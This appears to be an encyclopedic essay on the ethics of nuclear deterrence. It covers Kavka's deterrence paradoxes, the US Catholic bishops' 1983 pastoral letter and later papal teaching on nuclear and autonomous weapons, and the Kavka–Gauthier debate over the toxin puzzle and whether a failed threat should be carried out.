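According to Kavka, the paradoxes arise because an intention that someone forms deliberately is both the end of the act of forming it and the start of the act of carrying it out. We usually have no need to distinguish the two acts, because the reasons for intending to mow the lawn are also the reasons for mowing it. The reasons differ when a small country deters a larger one by being disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. This disposition is useful as long as nobody invades, but it would be disastrous if somebody did.

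One might object that an act cannot be right for someone who is unable to perform it. In the 1987 version, Kavka wrote that forming the intention would be right for agents "if they could." This partly meets the objection, but it also makes the right-good principle easier to defend. Its supporters can say that a good person would form the intention if he could, so his inability does not show that goodness and right action diverge. Kavka would presumably reply that anyone who could form it would no longer be entirely good.

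### A duty to become worse

A good leader might still form the intention indirectly, by becoming someone able to have it. He would have to learn to weigh reasons badly, for example by caring more about retribution than about the vital interests of innocent people. Kavka concludes that it can be right for a rational and good person to corrupt himself deliberately, or at least to try. This third paradox contradicts the virtue preservation principle, that it is wrong to deliberately lose or reduce one's moral virtue.

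Kavka imagines the leader entering something like a reeducation program, hoping it will change his values. This means treating himself as an object for outside influences to mold, an attitude Kavka calls odd but not uncommon. A lazy but ambitious student does much the same when he enrolls at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits.

Kavka notes that a defender whom the enemy thinks unwilling to retaliate can make the threat more credible by handing control of the sanction to a "retaliation-agent." Strategists had considered two kinds of agent, people known to want to punish the offense and machines programmed to retaliate automatically. Kavka adds a third, the defender's own future self. If no suitable person or machine is available, the defender may have to make himself into someone who would carry out the threat.

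Kavka mentions machines only to introduce this comparison, and in 1978 he did not ask whether a leader who used one would be less guilty. But he treats self-corruption as a fallback for when other retaliation-agents are unavailable. It seems to follow that a leader with a dependable machine would not need to corrupt himself, at least for the sake of a credible threat.

Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking killing from risking deliberately killing, and self-corruption is a risk of the second kind. Someone who drives a sick person to the hospital at a dangerous speed deliberately risks killing, because he knows he may hit somebody by accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang risks deliberately killing. He may not want to hurt anyone now, but he knows the gang may turn him into someone who kills on purpose. Similarly, a leader who sets out to corrupt himself risks becoming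 someone who will deliberately order retaliation if deterrence fails.

The distinction matters because restriction (iii) allows only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. A person who has taught himself to prefer vengeance to innocent lives may do other terrible things besides retaliating. Kavka acknowledges this in a footnote and limits his conclusion to situations in which the combined risk is small, but it could easily be too large. Suppose, in the earlier example, that hardening the leader also creates a 2 percent chance that he will start a war himself, killing 200 million people. That adds 4 million expected deaths, bringing the total to about 5 million. This is still fewer than the 10 million expected without the plan, but the chance that the leader will commit a massacre has risen from 0.5 percent to about 2.5 percent. An absolutist who was willing to overlook a 0.5 percent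 risk might well refuse to accept one of 2.5 percent.

Nagel had argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity was incoherent, because someone justified in making the sacrifice would preserve his integrity by making it. Kavka agrees that an act cannot be both justified and wrong. But he argues that a justified act can make a person morally worse later, and that this loss of virtue is real.

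The usual exceptions to the virtue preservation principle do not cover this case either. A doctor may suppress his sympathy for patients in unavoidable pain so that he can treat them better, but this changes only his feelings, not how he is disposed to act. A social worker may join a gang to reform it, expecting to absorb some of its values. The doctrine of double effect might excuse this change as a side effect, whereas the leader makes himself worse as his chosen means of preventing the attack.

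A more practical objection is that a leader who tried to corrupt himself would probably fail, so he would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that the leader could bluff while trying to acquire the intention to retaliate, and that when the possible disaster is large enough, even a slim chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Kavka also points out that some people already have the intention. For them the paradox is reversed, because it could be wrong for a partly corrupt person to reform if reforming meant losing the intention that prevents a war.

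This reversed version is more believable than the story of the reeducation program, and more disturbing, because nobody has to set out to become wicked. An officer who is already prepared to fire would only have to avoid thinking too hard about whether he should be. David Lewis, who otherwise sided with Kavka, similarly calls self-corruption artificial in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) and thinks "a deliberate slacking off in self-improvement" more likely.

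Kavka describes three people in special deterrent situations to show how unsure we are about judging such cases. The first refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen. We respect his love of virtue but suspect that he cares too much about his own purity. The second succeeds in corrupting himself, and we admire the sacrifice but wonder how good he can have been before. The third sincerely tries to become worse but fails because his virtue is too deep. Kavka thinks we are inclined to admire the third most, although he is the only one who fails to do what he set out to do.

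### How many real cases, and what to do about them

Kavka admitted that special deterrent situations would be rare in practice, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. He expected bluffing to fail mainly when the defender is a poor liar or a group that makes decisions collectively, or when the enemy is shrewd and knows the defender well. A nuclear state, with its long chain of command, may fit that description. Kavka also observed that writers on strategy often said nuclear deterrence would work only if the defender really meant to retaliate, and he cited Kahn and Kenny, who agreed on little else. If they were right, the paradoxes applied to the superpowers.

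By 1987 Kavka was more cautious. He thought the "existential" deterrent might well be enough against the adversaries of the time, so leaders could put off deciding whether to retaliate. But deterrence also had to work against future enemy leaders more willing to gamble, and a government might recognize such a leader too late, as the Western democracies had with Hitler. It was also unclear whether putting off the decision would make anyone more innocent. Kavka was inclined to say that a state intends to retaliate if it has the weapons and plans for using them, and would probably carry out those plans, even if its leaders have not made up their minds. He concluded that nobody knew whether the first paradox applied to nuclear deterrence, while Lewis thought it plainly did not.

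A bluff that would work may still be dishonest. Pruss (2025), in *Nuclear deterrence, part II*, compares a bluffing leader to someone who points a realistic fake pistol at an unarmed thief and shouts at him to drop a stolen phone. Pruss calls this deception but not a lie, because a threat is not a promise and the thief would have no right to feel betrayed if nobody fired. Deliberately acquiring a reputation for wickedness might be wrong, but Pruss doubts that a bluff requires one, since people can fear something they think only moderately likely. If so, a leader who can bluff successfully can deter in a way that is much easier to defend than anything Kavka's leader has to do.

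Kavka thought that his paradoxes would matter even if no one ever faced a special deterrent situation, because they would show that some widely accepted moral principles hold only if certain possible situations never arise. He also thought that people with extreme moral views need not be troubled by them. Act-utilitarians, who judge every act by its results, can accept all three paradoxes and give up the principles they contradict. "Extreme Kantians," who give moral significance only to a person's character and will, can reject the premise about catastrophes. Kavka found both views too one-sided. Most of us judge actions partly by their effects and people partly by their intentions and character, and we expect the two kinds of judgment to agree. He suspected that they could not always be reconciled, and ended the paper by saying that he saw no "entirely satisfactory way out."

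Kavka found a solution to the first paradox that satisfied him. He had already suggested in 1978 that the wrongful intentions principle needed an exception, and in the book he proposed exempting what he called problematic intentions. Carrying out such an intention would do harm, but its autonomous effects, those it has whether or not anyone carries it out, are good enough to outweigh that harm after allowing for the probabilities. He preferred this to David Gauthier's argument that carrying out the threat could be rational. Kavka conceded that there is something wrong with an intention to massacre people and with anyone who has it, but he denied that forming it must be wrong. This leaves the other two paradoxes unresolved, because a leader who does right by forming the intention still becomes a worse person.

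The Polish philosopher Martyna Pustoszkin has tried to keep the wrongful intentions principle without exception. *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych* separates the intention to deter, which is good because deterrence saves lives, from the intention to retaliate, which is bad because retaliation would be a massacre. A leader can have the good intention and postpone the decision about retaliating. This describes many real leaders quite well, but it helps less in a special deterrent situation, where a leader will probably fail to deter unless he also intends to retaliate.

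## The Catholic bishops' letter of 1983 and later Church teaching

Kavka resolved his first paradox by making an exception to the wrongful intentions principle. The Catholic bishops of the United States could not easily do the same, because their tradition forbids intending evil even to prevent a greater evil. But they did not want their country to disarm alone, and in 1982 Pope John Paul II had said that deterrence could still be morally acceptable. They tried to reconcile these positions in *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), a pastoral letter, or formal statement of teaching.

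### Seven years of testimony and drafts

The Second Vatican Council in the 1960s condemned the destruction of whole cities as "a crime against God and man." It described deterrence but did not judge whether it was moral, a question the American bishops took up a decade later. J. Brian Benestad, a theologian at the University of Scranton, traced their early answers in *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, published in Crisis Magazine. In January 1976 Archbishop Peter Gerety of Newark told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that owning nuclear weapons for deterrence might be excusable as the lesser of two evils, if the government made extraordinary efforts to negotiate reductions. That November, in their letter *To Live in Christ Jesus*, the bishops said it was wrong to attack civilian populations and "also wrong to threaten to attack them."

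Benestad argued that if a country may own the weapons but never use them on cities, its deterrent works only as long as the Soviet Union believes the country would use them anyway. Gerety had not addressed the constant deception this would require. The 1976 letter made the problem harder by ruling out the threat as well, and it left open whether simply owning the weapons amounts to a threat.

Cardinal John Krol of Philadelphia gave a fuller answer in September 1979, when he testified for the bishops in favor of SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet strategic arms. He said the declared intent to use nuclear weapons was wrong, but the bishops would tolerate possession as the lesser evil while negotiations moved toward eliminating nuclear deterrence. If that hope disappeared, he said, the Church would "almost certainly have to shift" to condemning possession too.

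After their general meeting of November 1980, the bishops appointed a committee of five, led by Joseph Bernardin, to write a letter on war and peace. The committee heard from people who had run American nuclear strategy and from lifelong protesters against it, and presented a first draft in June 1982. That month John Paul II told a United Nations session on disarmament, in a written message, that "in current conditions" deterrence based on balance could be judged morally acceptable, as a step toward progressive disarmament and not as an end in itself. He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, which always carried a real danger of explosion. Krol suggested that "tolerable" would have been more precise than "acceptable," because tolerating something means living with it passively for the sake of a greater good.

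The second draft came out in November 1982, and nearly three hundred bishops debated it for four days. According to Crisis Magazine's *The Morality of Deterrence*, a critical essay that quotes it at length, the draft condemned both the use of strategic nuclear weapons and the declared intent to use them, but tolerated deterrence for the time being because any nuclear state's actual use of its weapons would be worse. Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York warned that the draft could seriously divide the Church and the nation. The strategist Colin Gray was also largely critical, but thought the letter important enough to deserve a full reply (Gray 1983). In January 1983 the Americans discussed the matter at the Vatican with bishops from Europe, some of whose countries relied on American nuclear weapons for defense.

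The bishops approved the final text in Chicago on May 3, 1983. Thomas Gumbleton, a member of the drafting committee, recalled that fewer than ten voted against it (Pattison, 2022, *Bishops wrestled with possibility of nuclear annihilation in pastoral letter*).

### Three judgments on use

The bishops wrote in paragraphs 9 and 10 that readers should give some parts of the letter more weight than others. Some passages state universal moral principles, such as the immunity of noncombatants. Others apply those principles to facts that can change, and Catholics of good will may disagree about these applications.

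The bishops' judgment on cities, in paragraphs 147 to 149, is one of their principles. They wrote that nobody may use nuclear weapons to destroy population centers under any circumstances, "even after our own have already been struck." They concluded that no Christian can rightfully carry out orders or policies deliberately aimed at killing noncombatants. This judgment covers Kavka's nation N after the surprise attack, and it applies equally to the president who gives the order and the officer who turns the key.

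The bishops wrote in paragraphs 150 to 156 that they could not perceive any situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale." Their main concern was escalation. Military witnesses had told the committee that commanders in battle would probably lose control, use more weapons and widen the range of targets. NATO's policy at the time was to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, so the bishops were asking the alliance to give up part of its defense. Benestad had complained that the second draft asked for this without calling for stronger conventional forces. In the final version, the bishops urged NATO to move rapidly to a policy of "no first use" while building up an adequate alternative defense. They added in a footnote that this judgment, unlike the one on cities, leaves room for different opinions.

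The remaining case is a limited nuclear reply to a nuclear attack, which the bishops discussed in paragraphs 157 to 161. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening and could make precise decisions under stress, and whether commanders could keep hitting only military targets amid the destruction. They also asked what assurance there could be against computer errors during a nuclear exchange, given the accidents in peacetime. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thought a nuclear war could stay limited, but they did not say that every retaliatory use would be wrong. If they had, their own rule about intentions would have forbidden any deterrent that rested on an intention to retaliate.

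### The acceptance and its conditions

The bishops stated that rule in paragraph 178: a state that practices deterrence may not "intend to kill the innocent." American officials assured them that the United States had no such intention. William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to Bernardin in January 1983 that the country did not target "the Soviet civilian population as such," adding that "as such" had no deliberately opaque meaning. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, gave a similar assurance in February. Both letters arrived after the second draft, in which the bishops had condemned the declared intent behind American policy. In paragraph 179 of the final version, they noted that the assurances met the demand for noncombatant immunity, "in principle at least."

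The bishops were less reassured about what the weapons would do. In paragraph 180 they reported that the American war plan listed 60 military targets within the city of Moscow and 40,000 in the Soviet Union as a whole. Administration officials readily told them that the country was prepared to retaliate massively if necessary, and agreed that a large exchange limited to military targets could kill almost as many people as direct attacks on cities. The bishops judged in paragraph 182 that such strikes could well be disproportionate even if nobody aimed at civilians. Their strongest statement, in paragraph 193, called it "perverted political policy or moral casuistry" to excuse the unintended killing of a million people because they lived near a military target. The bishops rejected Ramsey's distinction between carrying out such a strike, which he agreed could be disproportionate, and threatening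 it, which he thought might not be.

Even so, in paragraph 186 they arrived at "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance of nuclear deterrence," which they considered inadequate as a long-term basis for peace. Paragraph 188 contains the conditions:

- deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, which rules out plans to fight a long nuclear war or to "prevail" in one;
- a state may keep enough weapons to deter but may not seek superiority;
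- a state must treat deterrence as a step toward disarmament, and judge each new weapon or doctrine by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

The bishops used these conditions to judge particular policies. In paragraph 190 they opposed missiles that could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos but were themselves easy to destroy, since such weapons seemed useful mainly for striking first. Several experts put the American MX and Pershing II in this category. The bishops supported a halt to new nuclear weapons, deep cuts on both sides and a ban on testing. In paragraph 189 they warned that more sophisticated command systems must not become "mere hair triggers for automatic launch on warning," which would fire on a report of incoming missiles before any had landed. Their concern was that a false alarm could start a war. They did not discuss whether automatic retaliation would change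 anyone's guilt.

Some bishops wanted the letter to go further in opposing deterrence. *The Challenge of Peace* acknowledges in paragraphs 197 and 198 that they thought deterrence had not produced disarmament, and that they feared governments would use even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons.

### Possession, declared policy and settled intention

McMahan charged the bishops with inconsistency. They held that it is wrong to intend to kill the innocent, and they recognized that some of the strikes the United States was planning would be disproportionate. But they accepted deterrence on strict conditions and declined to advocate unilateral disarmament. McMahan argued that if it is absolutely wrong to intend such strikes, the government should renounce them at once, whatever the consequences. He pointed out that the bishops would never have accepted burning cities, even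 on strict conditions. He inferred that they did not really think intending a massacre was as wrong as committing one, though their principle implied that it was. He also quoted J. Bryan Hehir, a priest who advised the drafting committee, as saying that in traditional moral theology a formed intention to do evil is as culpable as the deed.

Benestad, whose politics were far from McMahan's, made much the same complaint about the second draft. He thought that since the bishops judged major elements of American policy immoral, it would have been more consistent for them to find deterrence intolerable.

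The best reply is that possessing nuclear weapons, declaring a policy for using them, and having a settled intention to use them in a particular way are three different things. The bishops knew that declarations and real plans can differ, and in paragraph 164 they distinguished "declaratory policy" from "action policy." A government might keep missiles on submarines, say nothing about their targets, and have firmly decided never to fire at a city or kill civilians on a large scale. An enemy might still be afraid to attack it, which is what Bundy meant by the "existential" deterrent. This government doesn't intend to massacre anyone, so it doesn't violate the rule in paragraph 178. The bishops could therefore accept possession for a time and forbid the intention without contradicting themselves.

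This reply shows that the bishops' principles are consistent with each other, but it does much less to defend the American policy they were judging. They wrote in the letter's opening summary that a strategy of deterrence may not include an intention to use the weapons in a way that violates discrimination or proportionality. Officials had told them that the United States was ready to retaliate massively, and they thought that many of the planned strikes would be disproportionate. A government that has planned such strikes in detail and trained crews to carry them out is doing more than possessing weapons. By their own rule, the bishops should have told the United States to remove those strikes from its war plan immediately. The conditions in paragraph 188 do not include this demand, so McMahan's charge seems right on this point.

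Krol's word "tolerable" suggests another defense, that one may put up with an evil for a while if ending it suddenly would do more harm. McMahan describes a comparison by the British philosopher Barrie Paskins, in which a man is having an affair with a woman who depends on it so much that she might kill herself if he left. Paskins thought the affair was immoral but that ending it abruptly would also be wrong. He likewise recommended deep cuts in the Western arsenal instead of immediate abolition. McMahan replied that we find the story persuasive partly because many of us don't consider adultery absolutely forbidden.

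Applying the comparison to intentions raises a further problem. Weapons take years to dismantle, and removing them all at once might be dangerous, so it makes sense to give them up gradually. But a president can immediately give up the intention to destroy cities without dismantling any missiles. If that intention is what makes deterrence wrong, the president needs no transition period. Toleration is a more natural attitude for a bishop or a voter, who has to live with a policy someone else carries out, than for the person who has the intention.

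Officers are in a still more awkward position, because paragraph 148 forbids a Catholic missile officer to carry out an order to destroy a city. An officer who has decided to obey such an order has the willingness to massacre that Kenny condemned. If he has decided to refuse, the deterrent has one fewer officer than the enemy thinks. One officer makes little difference, but the bishops were addressing all of them, so a deterrent could survive this teaching only if most officers ignored it or the enemy believed that they would.

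### The complaint from strategists

Albert Wohlstetter, who had argued in the 1950s that a dependable second strike was hard to secure, thought the letter amounted to announcing a bluff. As he read it in a 1983 essay in *Commentary*, the bishops' advice was that the United States could keep the ability to attack noncombatants and draw some deterrent benefit from it, but must never use nuclear weapons, intend to use them or declare an intention to use them. He asked how this deception could work once the bishops had published it. *The Morality of Deterrence* raises the same worry in religious terms. It calls weakness "an occasion for sin" because an enemy who believes that conscience prevents its opponent from retaliating may give in to the temptation to attack.

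The objection is a little unfair to the final text, in which the bishops stopped short of forbidding every nuclear reply. The bishops also did not control the missiles. Soviet planners in 1983 had to guess what Ronald Reagan would do, and he had not promised to follow the letter. But the objection has some force against what the bishops hoped to achieve. They wanted to change how Americans thought about nuclear weapons, and the more they succeeded, the less reason an enemy would have to fear retaliation.

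Wohlstetter agreed with the bishops that it was wrong to threaten cities. He mainly objected that they had taken their strategic ideas from experts who saw no option between a suicidal attack on cities and no reply. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he argued that slogans such as "Deterrence Only" and "Use, Never" implied that the West should not reply even to a limited attack that left it with a great deal to lose. He wanted precise weapons, conventional where possible, that could destroy military targets and spare the people nearby. He thought a threat to use them would be easier to believe, because carrying it out would not be suicidal. He also believed the Soviet leaders valued their military power more than the lives of bystanders, so the threat would frighten them more.

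Wohlstetter was also right that some of the bishops' evidence did not support their conclusion. They cited a 1979 congressional study of the effects of nuclear war. In the most restricted Soviet attack it considered, 80 one-megaton warheads hit oil refineries, including some inside Philadelphia and Los Angeles, and killed about 5 million people. That scenario was not designed to limit deaths. An attack on warships in mid-ocean or on satellites, or a reply against similar targets, would kill far fewer civilians. He thought the bishops had also blurred the difference between saying that a limited war might escalate and saying that it almost certainly would.

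That difference matters less than he supposed when the stakes are so unequal. Suppose that a limited reply kills 1 million people if the war stays limited and 200 million if it does not, and let *e* be the chance of escalation. The expected number of deaths, in millions, is

(1 − *e*) × 1 + *e* × 200.

With a 95 percent chance of escalation, the expected death toll is about 190 million. With a 5 percent chance, it is still about 11 million, nearly all from the wider war. The limited strike itself accounts for most of the expected deaths only if the chance of escalation is below about half of one percent. Someone could therefore share Wohlstetter's optimism about controlling a nuclear war and still regard even a small strike as disproportionate. These figures alone are not enough to decide whether to reply, because failing to reply might invite further attacks.

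*The Morality of Deterrence* also objects that the second draft's conditions depended on continuing arms negotiations. Under those conditions, an unscrupulous enemy could make American deterrence immoral by refusing to negotiate, and American diplomats would lose the tactic of threatening to walk out. The essay also criticizes the ban on seeking superiority, because deterrence depends on the enemy's psychology and nobody can rule out an enemy whom only superior forces would deter. In the final version, the bishops partly answered the objection about negotiations by asking whether each new weapon made disarmament more or less likely, which a government can judge even when no negotiations are under way.

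The Catholic writer Michael Novak challenged the bishops' account of intention. In *National Review*, a month before the vote in Chicago, he wrote that the "fundamental moral intention" behind a nuclear deterrent is to avoid ever having to use it. McMahan, who quotes the line, replies that this intention ought to be easy to fulfill, since no one can force a country to fire its missiles. His reply identifies the problem with Novak's argument, which is about what a government hopes to achieve, while the bishops' rule concerns what it is prepared to do if its hopes fail. Like Ferrero's Masetto, a government can sincerely hope never to act on an intention that it really has. Novak's point does count against anyone who portrays the people who run a deterrent as eager for war.

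### From conditional acceptance to condemnation

Pope Francis gave up the position that John Paul II and the American bishops had taken. At a Vatican conference on disarmament in November 2017, he said that the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession" should be firmly condemned. At Hiroshima two years later, he said that possessing them was immoral, as was using them for war.

One can read this as a sign that the earlier acceptance had expired. Krol had warned in 1979 that the Church would turn against possession if the hope of negotiating the weapons away disappeared, and John Paul II had limited his judgment to "current conditions." But the superpowers did disarm to a large extent, which complicates this reading. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, and SIPRI's count for January 2026 is less than a fifth of that. Someone who took the 1983 conditions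 literally could have said that deterrence met them better in 2017 than when the bishops wrote. By 2017, however, the nuclear states were modernizing their remaining weapons and showed little sign of giving them up, so it had become hard to describe their deterrents as a step toward disarmament.

Francis's condemnation also removes the bishops' best reply to McMahan, which depended on separating possession from intention. Under his teaching, a government that keeps its missiles is to blame even if it resolves never to fire them. In 2017 he also cited the danger of an accidental detonation, which exists whatever the owner intends. Neither statement specified how quickly a state must give up its last weapon, so Catholics could accept both and still disagree about whether a state should disarm alone.

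Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, has continued in this direction since his election in 2025. In the foreword to a collection of his addresses published in July 2026, he wrote that true peace comes through disarmament and not through nuclear deterrence (The Catholic Herald, *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book*). The same month, a three-day Vatican summit on the security risks of AI ended with a declaration on limits for AI and nuclear arms. The signatories were experts (Catholic World Report, *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI*, 2026), so the declaration does not have the authority of Church teaching, but its aim is similar: "We must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" (quoted in Adibuah, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*, 2026).

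### Machines that decide to kill

The Church's teaching on autonomous weapons developed separately from its teaching on deterrence. In 2024 Francis asked G7 leaders to ban weapons that can operate in combat without human involvement. Two Vatican offices repeated the call in January 2025 in *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. They objected that such weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment and quoted Francis's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. They also worried that it would be a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that destroy on a large scale. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* places the note in a longer series of Vatican discussions with the AI industry.

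Leo took up the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is a papal letter with more authority than a speech or a note from a Vatican office. According to National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?*, no earlier encyclical had included the appeal to ban autonomous weapons. In paragraph 197 (reproduced by CCJR, a council of centers for Christian-Jewish relations, 2026), Leo observed that these weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control. He thought this violated the principle that armed force should be a last resort in self-defense, and he asked for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on military AI. His argument is about consequences, because a government that can fight without risking its own soldiers or asking anyone to pull a trigger may go to war more readily.

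The American bishops' conference, now known as the USCCB, published a guide to the encyclical's teaching on war. It includes a warning that AI speeds up conflict, makes it more impersonal and reduces victims to data. The bishops added that everyone suffers when acts of war become "inherently less human," including the soldiers and leaders on the side that has the machines. Some philosophers had raised a similar concern about deterrence, objecting that nuclear threats corrupt the people who make them. McMahan ridiculed this objection, finding it bizarre to worry about the moral health of presidents when millions of others might die. The bishops avoid most of this criticism because they put the loss of life first.

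Leo was more specific on October 30, 2026, shortly before governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. He said decisions about human life and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). He also said a reliable system was worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody could adequately foresee or control. On December 2 he urged a summit of Nobel peace laureates, whose program covered both nuclear threats and AI, to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace" (Catholic Standard, *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*).

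These statements would count heavily against a machine-held nuclear threat, although the popes were mostly speaking about weapons that pick out targets on a battlefield. Once an irrevocable device was switched on, nobody could exercise the oversight Leo asks for at the moment of killing. Choosing its targets and firing conditions beforehand might count as oversight, but Leo asks for informed oversight, and the designers could not know who would be alive in the target country, or whether the alarm was real, when the device fired years later. A recallable device would do better on this test, as long as someone survived to recall it and had time to find out what had happened.

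Human control would not be enough to satisfy the Church, however. A president might study the evidence, wait until he is certain who attacked, and then personally order the destruction of a city. In paragraph 148, the bishops condemned such an order and told Christians not to carry it out.

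## Whether a failed threat should be carried out: Gauthier, Lewis and the toxin puzzle

Kenny, Kavka and the American bishops all thought it would be wrong to destroy an attacker's cities after deterrence had failed. In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational for a leader to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to carry it out. The dispute depends on how intentions relate to reasons, a question Kavka had isolated the year before in his toxin puzzle, which does not involve war.

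### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that a billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars by tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will show whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once he has paid you.

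A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, so you would gladly drink if the prize were for drinking. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that, so you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You can see this in advance, and if you expect not to drink, you don't intend to. You can't solve this by planning to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, because anyone with that plan doesn't intend to drink either.

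Kavka's contract forbids giving yourself a reason to drink the toxin, for example by hiring a hit man to kill you if you don't. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. You can only grit your teeth and mutter that you will drink it, which is not the same as intending to.

Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, and not an order that people can give themselves. We can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us, and the same is true of beliefs. When we have good reasons to have an intention but none to act on it, two ways of judging whether the intention is rational conflict.

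Kavka's nation N faces the same difficulty. The toxin puzzle shows that the difficulty doesn't come from the conditional form of a deterrent intention or from morality, since the intention to drink has no condition attached and drinking the toxin would wrong nobody. The two cases differ in one important way. In the puzzle, your intention has already won you the money when you choose whether to drink, whereas a leader has to choose whether to retaliate only if his intention has failed to prevent the attack.

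The philosopher Daniel Farrell goes further than Kavka. According to Pustoszkin, Farrell holds that intentions, like beliefs, are not fully voluntary, so we should not call them right or wrong and can judge people good or bad only by what they do. This would remove the paradox of a right intention to do wrong. But a government can choose actions that will produce the intention, such as appointing officers who would want revenge, and we can judge those choices.

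### Gauthier's case for retaliating

Gauthier's argument starts from the conditions under which it pays to adopt a policy of retaliation. Let no attack be worth 1 to a state, an attack without retaliation *u*, and an attack with retaliation 0. Let *q* be the chance of an attack if the state does not intend to retaliate, and *p* the smaller chance if it does. Without the intention, the state's expected value is

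(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × *u* = 1 − *q* + *qu*.

With the intention, an attack would always lead to retaliation, so the expected value is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*.

The state does better with the intention when 1 − *p* is greater than 1 − *q* + *qu*, which simplifies to

*u* < 1 − *p*/*q*.

The right-hand side is the proportion by which the intention reduces the chance of attack. If *q* is 0.10 and *p* is 0.01, that proportion is 0.9, and the state should adopt the policy as long as *u* is below 0.9. If each strike would do equal harm, *u* is 0.5, and the expected value is 0.99 with the intention and 0.95 without it. If *u* is 0.95, the state does slightly better without the intention, with an expected value of 0.995 rather than 0.99. A state might put *u* that high if it thought its own missiles could turn a terrible war into human extinction.

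Only the ratio of *p* to *q* matters, so the limit on *u* would be the same if the chances were 1 percent and 0.1 percent. But once an attack has happened, neither chance is relevant. The state must choose between *u* and 0, so it does better not to retaliate if *u* is above 0. With these figures, the state therefore has reason to adopt the policy but not to carry it out whenever *u* is between 0 and 0.9.

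Gauthier resolved the conflict in favor of carrying it out. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the main argument in this way:

1. It is rational to intend to retaliate, because the intention has the highest expected value.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
3. Retaliation must therefore be rational.

Gauthier accepted that retaliating after a threat had failed would make things worse. But he thought that people should choose policies by their expected value and then act on them without recalculating at each step, since someone known to recalculate after every failure could never deter anyone. In his view, an action could be rational because it came from a rational policy, even if it had bad results.

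MacIntosh considers a reading of the argument on which "rational" describes whatever way of choosing best serves a person's aims. A person who can commit himself to retaliate has less to fear than one who can't, so his way of choosing seems better. This reading improves on inferring that retaliation is rational from the fact that we would benefit if it were, which might look like wishful thinking.

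The philosopher Mark Vorobej replied that even someone who chooses policies by their expected value has no reason to keep a policy of retaliating after an attack, because sparing the enemy is then the best policy. Gauthier could answer that the original calculation already included the chance of failure, so recalculating would count it twice. But the original calculation also included a 99 percent chance that nobody would attack, which made the policy worth adopting. After an attack, that chance is gone, and MacIntosh thinks a second calculation is proper.

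If a rational leader would abandon the policy after an attack, a well-informed enemy can predict this. So can the leader, who is then in the same position as the person in the toxin puzzle at midnight. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour concluded that Gauthier's reasoning makes sense only if some precommitment guarantees that the state will carry out its threat. A sealed instruction might partly serve this purpose. Pustoszkin mentions the British "letters of last resort," in which each new prime minister secretly states what a nuclear-armed submarine should do if an attack kills both the prime minister and the deputy. The prime minister can't reconsider the letter after such an attack, although the officers who open it still can.

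### Gauthier changes his mind

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defense of deterrence. He still thought that rational people could bind themselves to do things they would later prefer not to do, and he began with an example adapted from David Hume. You and I are farmers who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, and your crops ripen first. I will help you next week only if I expect you to help me a week later. But you are selling your farm and retiring to Florida, so once you have my help, you gain nothing by returning it. If you always choose whatever is best for you from that moment on, you can't sincerely promise to help me, and we will each harvest alone.

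Gauthier thinks a theory of rationality that leaves both farmers worse off must be mistaken. He proposes that you should keep a commitment if keeping it leaves you better off than you would have been had you never made it. Returning my help passes this test. Drinking the toxin passes too, because being ill with a million dollars is better than being well without it. Gauthier imagines the billionaire offering to let you spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that would deliver the toxin in the morning. You would surely accept. He argues that making up your mind to drink and getting a good night's sleep must be even better.

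Threats usually fail the same test. Gauthier imagines two neighbors who share the upkeep of a lane. One threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping, and the other stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave them both with a ruined lane. Had the first neighbor made no threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to letting it decay. A threat has to be carried out only after it has failed, unlike a promise to return help, which has to be kept only after it has succeeded. In the nuclear case, retaliation is worth 0, whereas a state that had made no threat would have had *u*, even if it had still been attacked.

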